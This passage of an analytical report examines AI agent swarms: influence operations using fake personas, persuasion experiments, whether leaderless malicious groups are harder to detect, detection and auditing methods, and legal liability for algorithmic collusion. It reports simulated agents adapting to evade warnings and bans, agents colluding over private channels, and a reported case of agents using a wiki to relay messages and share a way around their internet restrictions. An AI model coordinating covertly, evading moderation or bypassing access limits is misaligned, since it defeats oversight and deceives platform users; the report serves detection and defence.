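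| | Shared aim only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that boosted a teammate (%) | 82 | 96 | 94 |
| Campaigners' comments that went to a teammate (%) | 48 | 63 | 65 |
| Overlap in what pairs of campaigners re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts that contained the hashtag (%) | 42 | 47 | 54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

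As the first column shows, 82% of the campaigners' re-shares went to teammates. If they had picked posts at random from 49 equally active accounts, the figure would have been about 18%. The hashtag probably explains much of the difference. Only campaigners used it at first, so an agent looking for posts worth boosting would find its teammates without knowing that it had any. Human activists who have never met similarly find one another through slogans.

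Orlando and colleagues stress that joint planning added little once the campaigners had a list of names. The coordination behind that result may be less spontaneous than it looks. They write in the main text that the agents received no explicit guidelines on coordination, but in the appendix they describe the instructions in the second version as including "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the rise from 82% to 96% may therefore come from agents following instructions. The version with only a shared aim is better evidence that coordination can emerge without an order.

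In Ren and colleagues' simulated fraud ring, by contrast, private communication more than doubled the number of victims. The difference may be due to the tasks. A scam works better if accomplices play different roles, which they have to agree on, whereas anyone can boost a friendly post without consulting the others.

Better coordination brought the campaign more attention, but most of it was shallow. Ordinary users re-shared its posts more often, but comments per post stayed at about 0.33 and the audience became no more diverse. Sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing only a few campaign posts, while opponents took much longer. Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't imply agreement with the campaign. The ordinary users were also copies of the same model as the campaigners. Campaigners made up a fifth of the network, a share that no real operator could expect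 on a large platform.

### How persuasive one AI can be

Other experiments have tested how persuasive a single AI can be in conversation with real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than random members of the public, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had picked the topics themselves. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers.

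AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost at once, with 294 words on average, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

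This limit matters for swarms because a persona posing as a shopkeeper can't answer a neighbour with 300 words in under a second. It would have to write as briefly and slowly as a person, which would remove most of AI's advantage. It would still argue about as well as a coached debating champion, and an operator could run thousands of such personas.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

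### Campaigns that investigators have found

The closest publicly known match to a swarm is a commercial service that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. Its operators ran more than 100 political personas for clients and used Claude to write the posts. Claude also decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*. The accounts promoted or attacked European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests, depending on the client.

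This was probably a centrally managed network of personas, in the terms of the later study by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, because one system made the decisions for all the accounts. Its reach is uncertain. Candid.Technology reports that the personas engaged with thousands of legitimate accounts, while Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* says tens of thousands of users. Neither figure measures how many people replied or changed their minds.

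An older network was larger and its accounts interacted more, but it served a crypto scam instead of a political cause. In Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), Filippo Menczer, a co-author of the *Science* article, describes more than a thousand AI-driven accounts that his team found on Twitter in 2023. The "fox8" bots held realistic conversations with one another and with people. This fake engagement caused the site's recommendation algorithm to show their posts more widely, and the bots gained many followers. The team's own bot detector could not tell them from humans. The researchers noticed them only because some accounts had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusals, which mentioned OpenAI's content policy.

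Most of the state-linked campaigns in the laboratories' reports used AI in more limited ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks, including scam and hacking networks, that the company had disrupted since February 2024, and notes that operators repeatedly built AI into their existing workflows. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) illustrates one operation in which a single ChatGPT account generated a batch of comments that six X accounts then posted. This was synthetic consensus on a very small scale, but it did not require agents that plan or adapt.

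Reports of AI-assisted influence operations often involve China. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on other covert operations, which revealed to OpenAI a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. A refusal by one model may not stop such an operator, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

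OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another network, "Data Center Bandwagon", which probably originated in China and targeted data centre construction in the United States. Its members prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for posts in English and Chinese, and networks of fake accounts then spread cartoons, slogans and a false rumour about an OpenAI data leak.

OpenAI grades the reach of such campaigns on the six-level Breakout Scale. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reports that OpenAI put the data-centre campaign in Category One, the lowest. OpenAI gave the same grade to a cluster of accounts called "Tech and Tariffs", whose posts stayed on one platform. The operations in an earlier OpenAI report got no higher than the second level, and The Decoder adds that none attracted much real interaction, though some had replied to their own posts to look popular.

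Other campaigns used AI to help propagandists produce material rather than to create fake crowds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) discusses two more cases from Anthropic's latest threat report. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to mass-produce articles.

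AI seems to make propaganda easier to produce without making it less credible. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a study of one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles no less credible than the old ones.

### Whether any of it changes minds

The best evidence for doubting that such networks sway voters comes from Russia's state-backed Twitter campaign before the 2016 American election, still among the most famous influence operations ever run. Eady and colleagues (2023), cited by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues in their article, found that just 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind the campaign. The researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

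Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't overturn this. Their participants were paid and talked to the AI for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with a stranger in a comment thread. Suppose a swarm still had such conversations with 100,000 people in an electorate of ten million. If each person's opinion moved by 12.9 points out of 100, the electorate's average opinion would move by 0.13 points, falling to about 0.02 some months later. That could matter in a very close vote, but only if the changes in opinion changed how people voted. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than persuasive skill.

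Schroeder, Cha and colleagues reply that the Russian campaign also aimed to sow uncertainty and distrust, so it was not a complete failure even though it did not change opinions. They also blame its weakness partly on human labour. People are expensive and slow, and can test only a few versions of a message. AI could remove these limits.

The reply about labour is plausible but has little evidence so far. The operators that OpenAI caught could already produce text easily in any language, and most still reached almost nobody, which suggests that their main problem was finding an audience, not writing. A swarm might find one in ways that these operators did not try, by joining communities and earning followers over months, or by manipulating a recommendation algorithm as the fox8 bots did. But the reply then depends on a kind of political operation that nobody has yet observed.

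Distrust is harder to assess. If a campaign counts as successful whenever people hear about it and lose faith in what they read, researchers can't use an opinion survey to show that it failed. They would have to compare trust in elections between people who encountered the campaign and similar people who did not.

A swarm of AI personas that reaches few people directly can still reach many more if those people have audiences of their own. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that this limits a swarm's direct reach, but that those online include journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio talk shows. Radio listeners can't inspect the accounts that started a claim. Journalists and election monitors may also mistake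 the view of a few hundred personas for national opinion.

The known cases may be unusually weak, since investigators catch careless operators more easily than careful ones. Menczer believes that many more networks like fox8 remain undetected. He may be right, but their number would not show that they are effective. To find out, researchers would need to know which users saw which posts, as they did for 2016. Menczer writes that researchers no longer have access to the platform data needed even to monitor this kind of manipulation.

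## Why a group without a leader is harder to detect and break up

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, a simulation study that Ren and colleagues released in July 2025, is the best-known evidence that leaderless groups of agents do more harm than groups with a leader. Whether leaderless groups are also harder to find and break up is a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on the mathematics of networks and of rare events.

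### An experiment with and without a leader

The simulated society had 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious agents. An agent acted about once every 50 time steps. Ren and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

The malicious agents spread false news on a simulated social network. In a simulated online shop, malicious buyers praised malicious sellers' goods and gave honest sellers bad reviews. The researchers measured harm by what ordinary users did, such as sharing a false post or buying from a malicious seller.

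In the groups with a leader, one agent watched the group's progress, decided what to do (for example, boost a false story that few people had seen) and sent instructions to the active members. In the leaderless groups, each agent chose for itself which of its partners' posts to support.

The leaderless groups consistently did more harm in both settings. The social network experiment gave the same result with Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. Ren and colleagues explain that leaderless agents behaved in more varied ways and so explored the system more thoroughly, while agents under a leader came to behave alike. This is plausible because a leader that misjudges which story will spread misdirects the whole group, but when a hundred agents choose for themselves, some will choose well and the others can copy them.

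But the experiment gave the leaderless agents a lot of help. Each one knew how many partners it had, saw a record of the group's progress and read the lessons its partners had drawn from their own attempts. When Ren and colleagues removed these lessons, the group did less harm. The experiment therefore compares two ways of running a team whose members already share information. Agents with different owners would first have to find one another and then decide whether to share anything.

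The set-up also put the leader at a disadvantage. The leader presumably ran on the same small model as the others, and because each of the 100 agents acted once in 50 steps, it had only about two to instruct at any time. This gave it little chance to make many accounts act together, which may be a leader's main advantage.

Ren and colleagues report the effect of group size inconsistently. Their introduction describes a "phase transition", in which one malicious agent reduces the spread of misinformation but more than ten increase it sharply. In their results, likes, comments and reposts rise steadily as the group grows from one agent to 100, and then begin to level off. With a threshold near ten, a platform could make a group harmless by keeping it below that size. But if the effect levels off as the group grows, the first few agents would do a large part of the damage, and shrinking a group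 from 100 to 50 would prevent less than half of it.

### Warnings, advance education and bans

Ren and colleagues separately tried three defences: advising ordinary users in advance on how to spot misinformation, putting a warning on every malicious post from the halfway point onwards, and having GPT-4 periodically review each account's recent activity, then banning the accounts it judged harmful.

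Warnings worked best, slowing the spread of false news and stopping the malicious sellers' profits from growing. Bans came second and advance education third. The agents adapted, though. After the warnings, they wrote many more new posts in more careful language. After the bans, the remaining agents became less conspicuous, so GPT-4 caught a smaller share of them. Ren and colleagues conclude that traditional interventions fail because agents adapt, but that is hard to reconcile with their own finding that warnings stopped the sellers' profits from growing.

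However, the warnings were unrealistically accurate, marking every malicious post and no honest one. In the simulated fraud ring, warnings were less complete and made little difference, while bans worked much better.

GPT-4's accuracy was 94.7% at the second check and fell to 91.3% by the tenth. If a tenth of the accounts are malicious, a detector that flagged nobody would score 90%. An accuracy of 91.3% means 87 mistakes per 1,000 accounts, but it doesn't show which kind of mistakes they were. GPT-4 could have missed 87 of the 100 malicious agents and accused no one falsely, or caught all 100 and banned 87 honest users.

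### Results with stronger models

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with a frontier model, but related experiments give mixed results. Orlando and colleagues simulated a political campaign using Llama 3.3 70B, a model about ten times larger. When campaigners planned together through a central agent, their average post set off a slightly larger chain of re-shares and comments than when they only knew who their teammates were (4.56 posts against 4.26). This at most partially contradicts Ren and colleagues' result that central direction made agents less effective, because the central agent only combined the campaigners' own proposals and did not assign tasks.

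*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of a harmless task, suggests that a team's structure may matter less when the model is better. Teams of language models guarded an area against intruders, under either central or decentralised control. Teams using a low-cost model lost three to five defenders over five runs to contacts that were not hostile. Teams using a near-frontier model lost none under either form of control.

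In the simulated fraud ring, one of the most successful fraudsters acted as leader although no one had appointed it. So it remains unclear whether leaderless groups do more harm in general. Ren and colleagues' result may hold only for weak models, or for tasks in which trying many different things helps.

### What happens when a platform removes members

The argument that leaderless groups are harder to break up has a firmer basis. Suppose 99 agents take orders from one leader and have no contact with each other, an arrangement that network theorists call a star. If a platform removes the leader, the other 99 can't coordinate. If it removes 50 agents at random instead, the leader has an even chance of surviving and keeping the rest together.

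In a leaderless group, any two agents might be in contact. Let each pair among $n$ agents be linked with probability $p$, so that an agent has $c=(n-1)p$ contacts on average. If the platform removes a random share $f$ of the agents, each survivor keeps about $c(1-f)$ contacts. A message can travel through the group only if each agent that receives it passes it on to more than one new agent on average. The group therefore stays largely connected as long as

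$$c(1-f) > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f < 1-\frac{1}{c}.$$

Ren and colleagues linked each pair of simulated users with a probability of 0.1. For 100 agents, that gives $c = 9.9$ and a threshold of about 0.90, so the platform would have to remove about 90 agents to break up the group. After 50 removals, nearly all of the other 50 agents would still be connected, and after 80, roughly three quarters of the remaining 20 would be. The formula is exact only for very large networks, and Ren and colleagues' experiment does not test it because they never removed a leader.

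Engineers use the same property when they design honest teams of agents. *Who's the Mole?* (2025), a study of malicious agents inside such teams, describes a coordinator as a single point of failure and groups of equals as more robust but harder to coordinate. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) worries that attackers will target the leader, and proposes that several agents answer a question at once while others score the answers. Such designs would also protect a criminal team from a platform's moderators.

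The calculation may overstate how hard leaderless groups are to break up, for two reasons. First, banned accounts stop posting, so removing half of a group's accounts hurts it even if the rest stay connected. Second, real networks rarely have links spread as evenly as the calculation assumes. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) cites research in which language-model agents that chose their own contacts formed networks where a few agents had far more links than the rest. A platform could break up such a group faster by removing those few agents, even though none of them gives orders.

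Agents that recognise each other's posts in a public feed don't need private links, so removing some of them doesn't make it harder for the rest to find each other. A group with a leader may also recover from losing it if another agent can take over.

### A leaderless group that depended on one wiki

A group without a leader can still depend on a single place to communicate. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analyses a real case that investigators from the Nightingale Collective made public in September 2026. Over about six weeks, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models doing web research used a small German wiki as a message board. Murtuza describes no agent in charge. The agents posted roughly 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names, passing on answers to timed research questions and sharing a way around the restrictions on their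 internet access.

A volunteer moderator fought the agents by hand, at times deleting about 100 pages a day, and restored the vandalised front page at least nine times. Murtuza could match 3,969 deletions to page histories, and on average a page had 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before. But 53 agents restored pages that the moderator had deleted.

Murtuza takes the drop in edits as a sign that deletion discouraged the agents more often than it provoked them. The evidence for this is weak because moderators tend to delete pages that have just been busy, and busy pages usually become quieter anyway. Agents that gave up on one page could also have moved to another. Closing the wiki to new edits would have been much more effective than targeting any page or agent, since it would have silenced the whole board at once, at least until the agents found another site.

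### Why judging accounts one at a time fails

A platform has to find a group's members before it can remove them. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, GPT-4 could identify malicious accounts because each one spread false news. Most synthetic consensus is harder to spot. If a hundred personas each write that they oppose a new bus lane, none of them has posted anything false or unusual. The deception is that they appear to be independent, and nobody can detect their coordination by looking at a single account.

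When colluders are rare, even a good test of single accounts can flag more honest users than colluders. The table applies a hypothetical test, which flags 95% of colluders and 2% of honest users, to a population like Ren and colleagues' and to a platform where one account in a thousand colludes.

| | Simulated network | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Colluders | 100 | 1,000 |
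| Colluders flagged | 95 | 950 |
| Honest users flagged | 18 | 19,980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 84% | 4.5% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but on the large platform about 21 of every 22 flagged accounts are honest. To make even half of the flags correct, the platform would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to less than 0.1%. Results from simulations in which a tenth of the accounts are malicious are therefore a poor guide to how many innocent people a real platform would accuse.

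### Looking for groups instead

A platform can do better by comparing accounts with each other. It might link two accounts that often share the same posts, use similar wording or become active at the same time, and then look for clusters of linked accounts.

Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are colluding, and a comparison of all the roughly 500 billion pairs wrongly links one honest pair in a million but detects only 10% of colluding pairs. An honest account would have about one false link on average, and probably no honest account would have ten. Each colluder would have about 100 links to other colluders. A weak signal between pairs can therefore clearly expose a large group, even one without a leader.

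This calculation assumes that false links occur independently, which they often don't. Football fans all post when their team scores, and supporters of a cause share the same petition. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends, memes and hashtags produce similar patterns without any deliberate strategy. These crowds also form dense clusters, so a platform that looks for groups will sometimes accuse whole groups of innocent users.

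Small groups are also much harder to find. With the same comparison, each member of a group of 20 would have only about two links to its partners, which is hard to distinguish from the one false link of an average honest account. A platform also cannot test every possible group, because 100 accounts contain about 17 trillion different groups of ten.

To test group detection on real data, Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, most of which covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025, and planted campaigns written by a language model. Each campaign used 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, so the researchers knew exactly which channels belonged together. These channels mostly published ordinary posts and pushed a fictional story in between.

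Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign no longer left those traces. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did better, finding loud campaigns even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, but it missed quiet ones. It also raised more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others.

The researchers then repeated the test inside a simulated copy of Telegram, and every detector failed. The simulated channels all ran on one language model, and their posts were about 40 times more uniform in meaning than those in the real data, so the campaigns no longer stood out. A detector's score in a society of language models may therefore poorly predict how well it would work among people.

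### How a test can find collusion that isn't there

Murtuza also searched the wiki's logs for statistical signs of coordination, and the first attempt went wrong in an instructive way. The usual method has three steps:

1. List all pairs of edits to the same page within a day of each other.
2. Count how many of these pairs come from two different agents.
3. Shuffle the agents' names among the edits many times, and check how often chance alone produces a count as extreme as the real one.

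The first analysis would have found coordination in any data, because the program discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before counting. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs had to come from different agents, so the real count was always 100% and the shuffled counts could never be higher. The shuffling suggested that a result this extreme would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 times, but because of this flaw, that figure was not evidence of coordination.

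A test of timing can miss coordination that is obvious to anyone who reads the posts. In the corrected test, different agents had made 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%), which was fewer than chance would produce because single agents often edited the same page several times in a row. Yet the agents were plainly working together, since nearly a third of all edits contained messages to other agents or similar signs of relayed information.

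*Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the AI-agent social network Moltbook, has a similar weakness. It inferred coordination from similar account names and overlapping activity over nine days, and acknowledges that it may have missed more sophisticated coordination.

### Auditing messages and actions

Whoever runs a team of agents can observe much more than a social network can. *Colosseum* audits such teams by comparing what the agents write with what they do. Its measure of actions starts from an agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have gained by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. For a suspected group $S$,

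$$\text{coalition advantage} = (\text{average regret outside } S) - (\text{average regret inside } S).$$

A positive value means that the members of $S$ did better than their teammates, relative to what each could have achieved. To measure communication, a language model scores the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

In tests of 19 models, the researchers gave two agents in a team a private channel without suggesting that they use it against the others. The pair's advantage rose with 11 models, but the message score rose by a full point or more with only two. When the researchers told the pair to look after its own interests, both measures rose with 15 models. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often acted normally, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

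The advantage rose with 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence that agents collude without being told to, because the advantage would rise with about half of the models by chance even if the private channel had no effect. The more useful finding is that the measures of words and actions were only weakly related across models, even among pairs instructed to favour themselves. An auditor who reads messages but ignores actions will therefore probably miss some collusion.

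*Colosseum* also found that a hidden group was most effective when it included an agent that controlled shared resources, such as the one that distributed supplies to hospital departments. An auditor can therefore start with the most powerful positions, even in a team without a leader. But *Colosseum*'s method assumes that the auditor already knows who belongs to the suspected group, which an investigator of a leaderless group still has to find out.

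The problem is worse when the agents have different owners. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws and Lazou, 2026) studies systems in which an agent does part of a task and passes the rest to an agent that someone else runs, so nobody can observe the whole process. A single malicious agent could cause up to 100% of tasks to fail, or extract up to 94% of the relevant earlier tasks from honest agents. Laws and Lazou propose recording every action cryptographically so that no agent can later deny what it did, and having an auditor use the record to trace harm to the agent responsible. This could work well for companies that agree to keep such a record before they do business together, but a gang that runs its agents elsewhere would have no reason to take part.

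### What still exposes a leaderless group

Agents that share a goal tend to behave alike even if nobody coordinates them. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, campaigners that didn't know who their teammates were still wrote very similar posts. The posts' average similarity was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for ordinary users, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of campaigners also had more than twice as much overlap in what they re-shared as pairs of ordinary users did.

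But comparing the campaigners with ordinary users is too easy a test, because genuine supporters of one candidate would also resemble one another. A fairer test would compare the campaigners with real volunteers.

Ren and colleagues also found clusters. They sorted the 1,000 simulated users into 20 groups and describe three of them, including one made up mainly of malicious agents and another that was mixed. However, they sorted the users by the agents' private notes reflecting on their experience. A social network would have only the public posts, unless it also ran the agents.

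A shared language model is another clue. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a simple program to distinguish their simulated channels' posts from real posts by the same channels. Given one of each, it would pick out the machine-written post 96% of the time. Some of that success may come from differences in subject, because the simulated channels wrote about the war far more often than the real ones. Many honest people also use language models to write or translate, so machine-written text isn't proof of a fake account. The clue is stronger when hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts write in the same machine style about the same subject.

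Repeated activity can also expose a group. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) looks for distorted totals and reused accounts. If the same 200 accounts praise one obscure share in March and another in June, coincidence is a poor explanation, even if each campaign looked natural by itself.

These clues can also point to people who have good reasons to act together. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey of detection methods, warns that tools for suppressing coordinated behaviour could be used against minority groups. A small community that posts in its own language about one local injustice would register as unusually uniform on most of the detectors described here.

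## Why the law struggles when nobody agreed and nobody is in charge

An investigator who has found agents acting together still has to show that somebody broke the law. Cartel cases depend on whether competitors agreed with each other, while fraud and manipulation cases mostly depend on what somebody knew or intended. Every case also needs a defendant who can pay, go to prison or obey a court order. A fraudster who tells a hundred agents to push a worthless share is easy to convict once caught, because the instructions are evidence of the plan. But if the agents of two petrol stations have learned not to undercut each other, the owners may have done nothing illegal, even though they are easy to find.

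### What counts as an agreement

American cartel law rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Charging the same price as a rival is not a conspiracy. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In *Twombly* (2007), it threw out a complaint that described telephone companies behaving alike but gave too little reason to think they had agreed to do so. Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", such as a secret meeting or a price rise that would have been foolish for a company acting alone.

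European law reaches somewhat further. As Schlechtinger and colleagues explain, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations, and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation. Companies may not use direct or indirect contact to influence a rival's conduct or reveal their own plans, but they may watch their rivals and adapt intelligently to what they do.

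The two station owners form a cartel under either law if they agree by phone to charge €1.90 a litre. But if their agents reach that price by reading each other's signs, the owners have probably broken neither law, even though drivers pay the same. Schlechtinger and colleagues point out that nobody can be held legally responsible for a market outcome as such. They also warn that fast-learning software may make it impossible to tell from the outcome whether sellers cooperated or just observed each other well.

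The law can deal more easily with agents that fix prices by sending messages, although their owners may say they knew nothing about it. The European Court of Justice considered a similar excuse in *VM Remonts* (2016), where a contractor had used one company's bid for a school food contract to prepare two competing bids. The court held that a company is liable for an outside contractor's collusion if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the contractor's aims, or could reasonably have foreseen them and accepted the risk. The case was about people, but the same reasoning could make an owner liable for letting a pricing agent email competitors and never reading the emails.

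Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) makes a similar distinction in *AI and collusion* (2026). Rivals clearly break the law if they agree on prices and have software carry out the deal, as two sellers of posters on Amazon did in a 2016 case. When algorithms merely react to each other in predictable ways, the British cartel ban applies only if this amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.

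The CMA's power to run market investigations is better suited to tacit collusion, because it can remedy harmful coordination without establishing that the companies reached an understanding. It could, for example, make the petrol stations change how they publish or update prices. But a market investigation does not lead to fines for past conduct, and it usually takes more than a year, by which time the sellers may have replaced their agents.

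### Why a shared supplier is easier to sue

The largest dispute over pricing software so far concerns rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend what landlords should charge. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of these programs used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

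The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that the landlords had agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage and to use software they knew would align their prices. Each landlord had signed a contract with RealPage, so the government could point to real agreements even if the landlords had signed none with each other.

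The complaint also says that RealPage and landlords used the saying about a rising tide lifting all ships to explain how the software moved prices. It alleges that competing landlords discussed pricing strategy at meetings for users, and it describes "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. A court could infer a common plan from this evidence without having to understand how the model worked.

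A federal judge approved the department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally can't use competitors' confidential data.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Limits on price rises and price cuts must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own.
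- A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the department may extend by up to 18 months.

RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing in its settlement with the Justice Department, and North Carolina's own case stayed open, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. A lawyer for RealPage said the deal confirmed that the company's product changes were legal.

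Renters brought a separate class action. On 15 October 2026, a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements in which 41 property companies will pay about $360 million, but the case against RealPage itself continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The landlords deny wrongdoing. The court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A legal expert in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) says the settlement is not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing. The payments show that the landlords preferred settling to risking a trial, but not that using a common pricing program is illegal.

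The government's settlement mainly restricts data sharing and still lets rival landlords use the same model. An American appeals court drew a similar distinction in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), holding that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade just by licensing the same pricing software. By then, the guests who sued no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another.

British enforcers are also looking for evidence that competitors shared data. According to the law firm TLT, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in March 2026 into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had exchanged sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, which is also under investigation.

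Enforcers have much less evidence of an agreement when agents are independent. Suppose the two petrol stations use different models, and each agent reads only the prices on public signs. The stations then have no common contract, pool no confidential data and attend no users' meetings. If both stations use the same general-purpose language model, they have a common supplier, but it may not know that either station uses the model to set prices, let alone that the two compete.

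### What somebody must have intended

Laws against fraud and market manipulation don't usually require an agreement, so a single trader can break them. Most require a guilty state of mind, but this requirement is stricter in some laws than in others.

| Rule | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| US securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud; appeals courts generally accept recklessness |
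| US commodity price manipulation, in its traditional form | Specific intent to create an artificial price |
| US spoofing | Intent to cancel an order before it trades |
| UK fraud by false representation | Dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading, and intent to gain or cause loss |
| EU market manipulation, as a regulatory offence | Often none; a false signal or an artificial price can be enough |

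Intent is rarely hard to prove in a scam, because somebody has told the agents to take people's money. It is harder to prove when an owner has only told a trading agent to make a profit. Nobody told the simulated speculators to inflate a bubble. If real agents inflated one, a prosecutor who had to prove that somebody wanted an artificial price might not find anyone who did.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), two automated traders had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and a Singapore court had to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake. The judges couldn't simply ask what the software intended, so they looked at what its programmer knew and believed. This made sense because the program did exactly what the programmer had written, but the programmer of a learning agent may have no belief about the strategy it will find.

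Prosecutors can also try to prove recklessness. An owner who reads a warning that an agent may be inflating prices and leaves it running has consciously taken a risk. But a rule that depends on knowledge also discourages firms from testing their agents, because a record of a problem can be used against them in court, and without one they can claim to be surprised. American courts treat deliberate ignorance, but not ordinary carelessness, as knowledge. The person must have believed that the fact was probably true and taken steps to avoid confirming it.

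European market abuse rules avoid much of this problem because they depend on the effect of a trade or order, so they might cover agents that create a bubble. Traders that collude by holding back are harder to catch, because the harm comes partly from trades that never happen, and a trader normally has no duty to trade. Without proof of an agreement, neither manipulation law nor cartel law fits this conduct well.

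### Who answers for what the agents do together

Suppose a petrol station owner subscribes to a pricing agent that a software company runs on a laboratory's language model. The laboratory is the developer, the software company is the operator (lawyers often say "deployer"), and the station owner is the user. A court could hold any of them responsible, but each has a reasonable excuse if the harm comes from how several agents interact.

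| Party | Reason to hold it responsible | Its excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It trained habits into the model that every copy shares | It doesn't know which markets the agents work in, and can't control downloaded copies |
| Operator | It writes the instructions, sees the logs and can stop the agent | The agent might be harmless next to a different competitor |
| User | It chose the goal and keeps the extra profit | It asked only for a profit and may not understand the agent |

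British regulators say that an organisation using an AI agent remains responsible for complying with the law, even when the agent acts autonomously. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom, took this position in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026).

That principle works well for a single agent. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a bereavement fare, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Everyone knew which company's chatbot had given the advice and who had relied on it.

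The DRCF accepts that this becomes less clear with many agents. Errors can pass from one agent to the next, and the datasets they use may blend until nobody can say who is responsible for them. The network may do harm even when no single agent looks problematic.

The usual legal test of causation also counts the same harm twice here. Under that test, a defendant caused a harm if it would not have happened without their conduct. Suppose drivers overpay the two stations by €100,000 a year in total, and either station could have prevented this by competing. The first station's owner then caused the full €100,000 of harm. The same is true of the second owner, so together they caused €200,000 of harm, twice what drivers lost.

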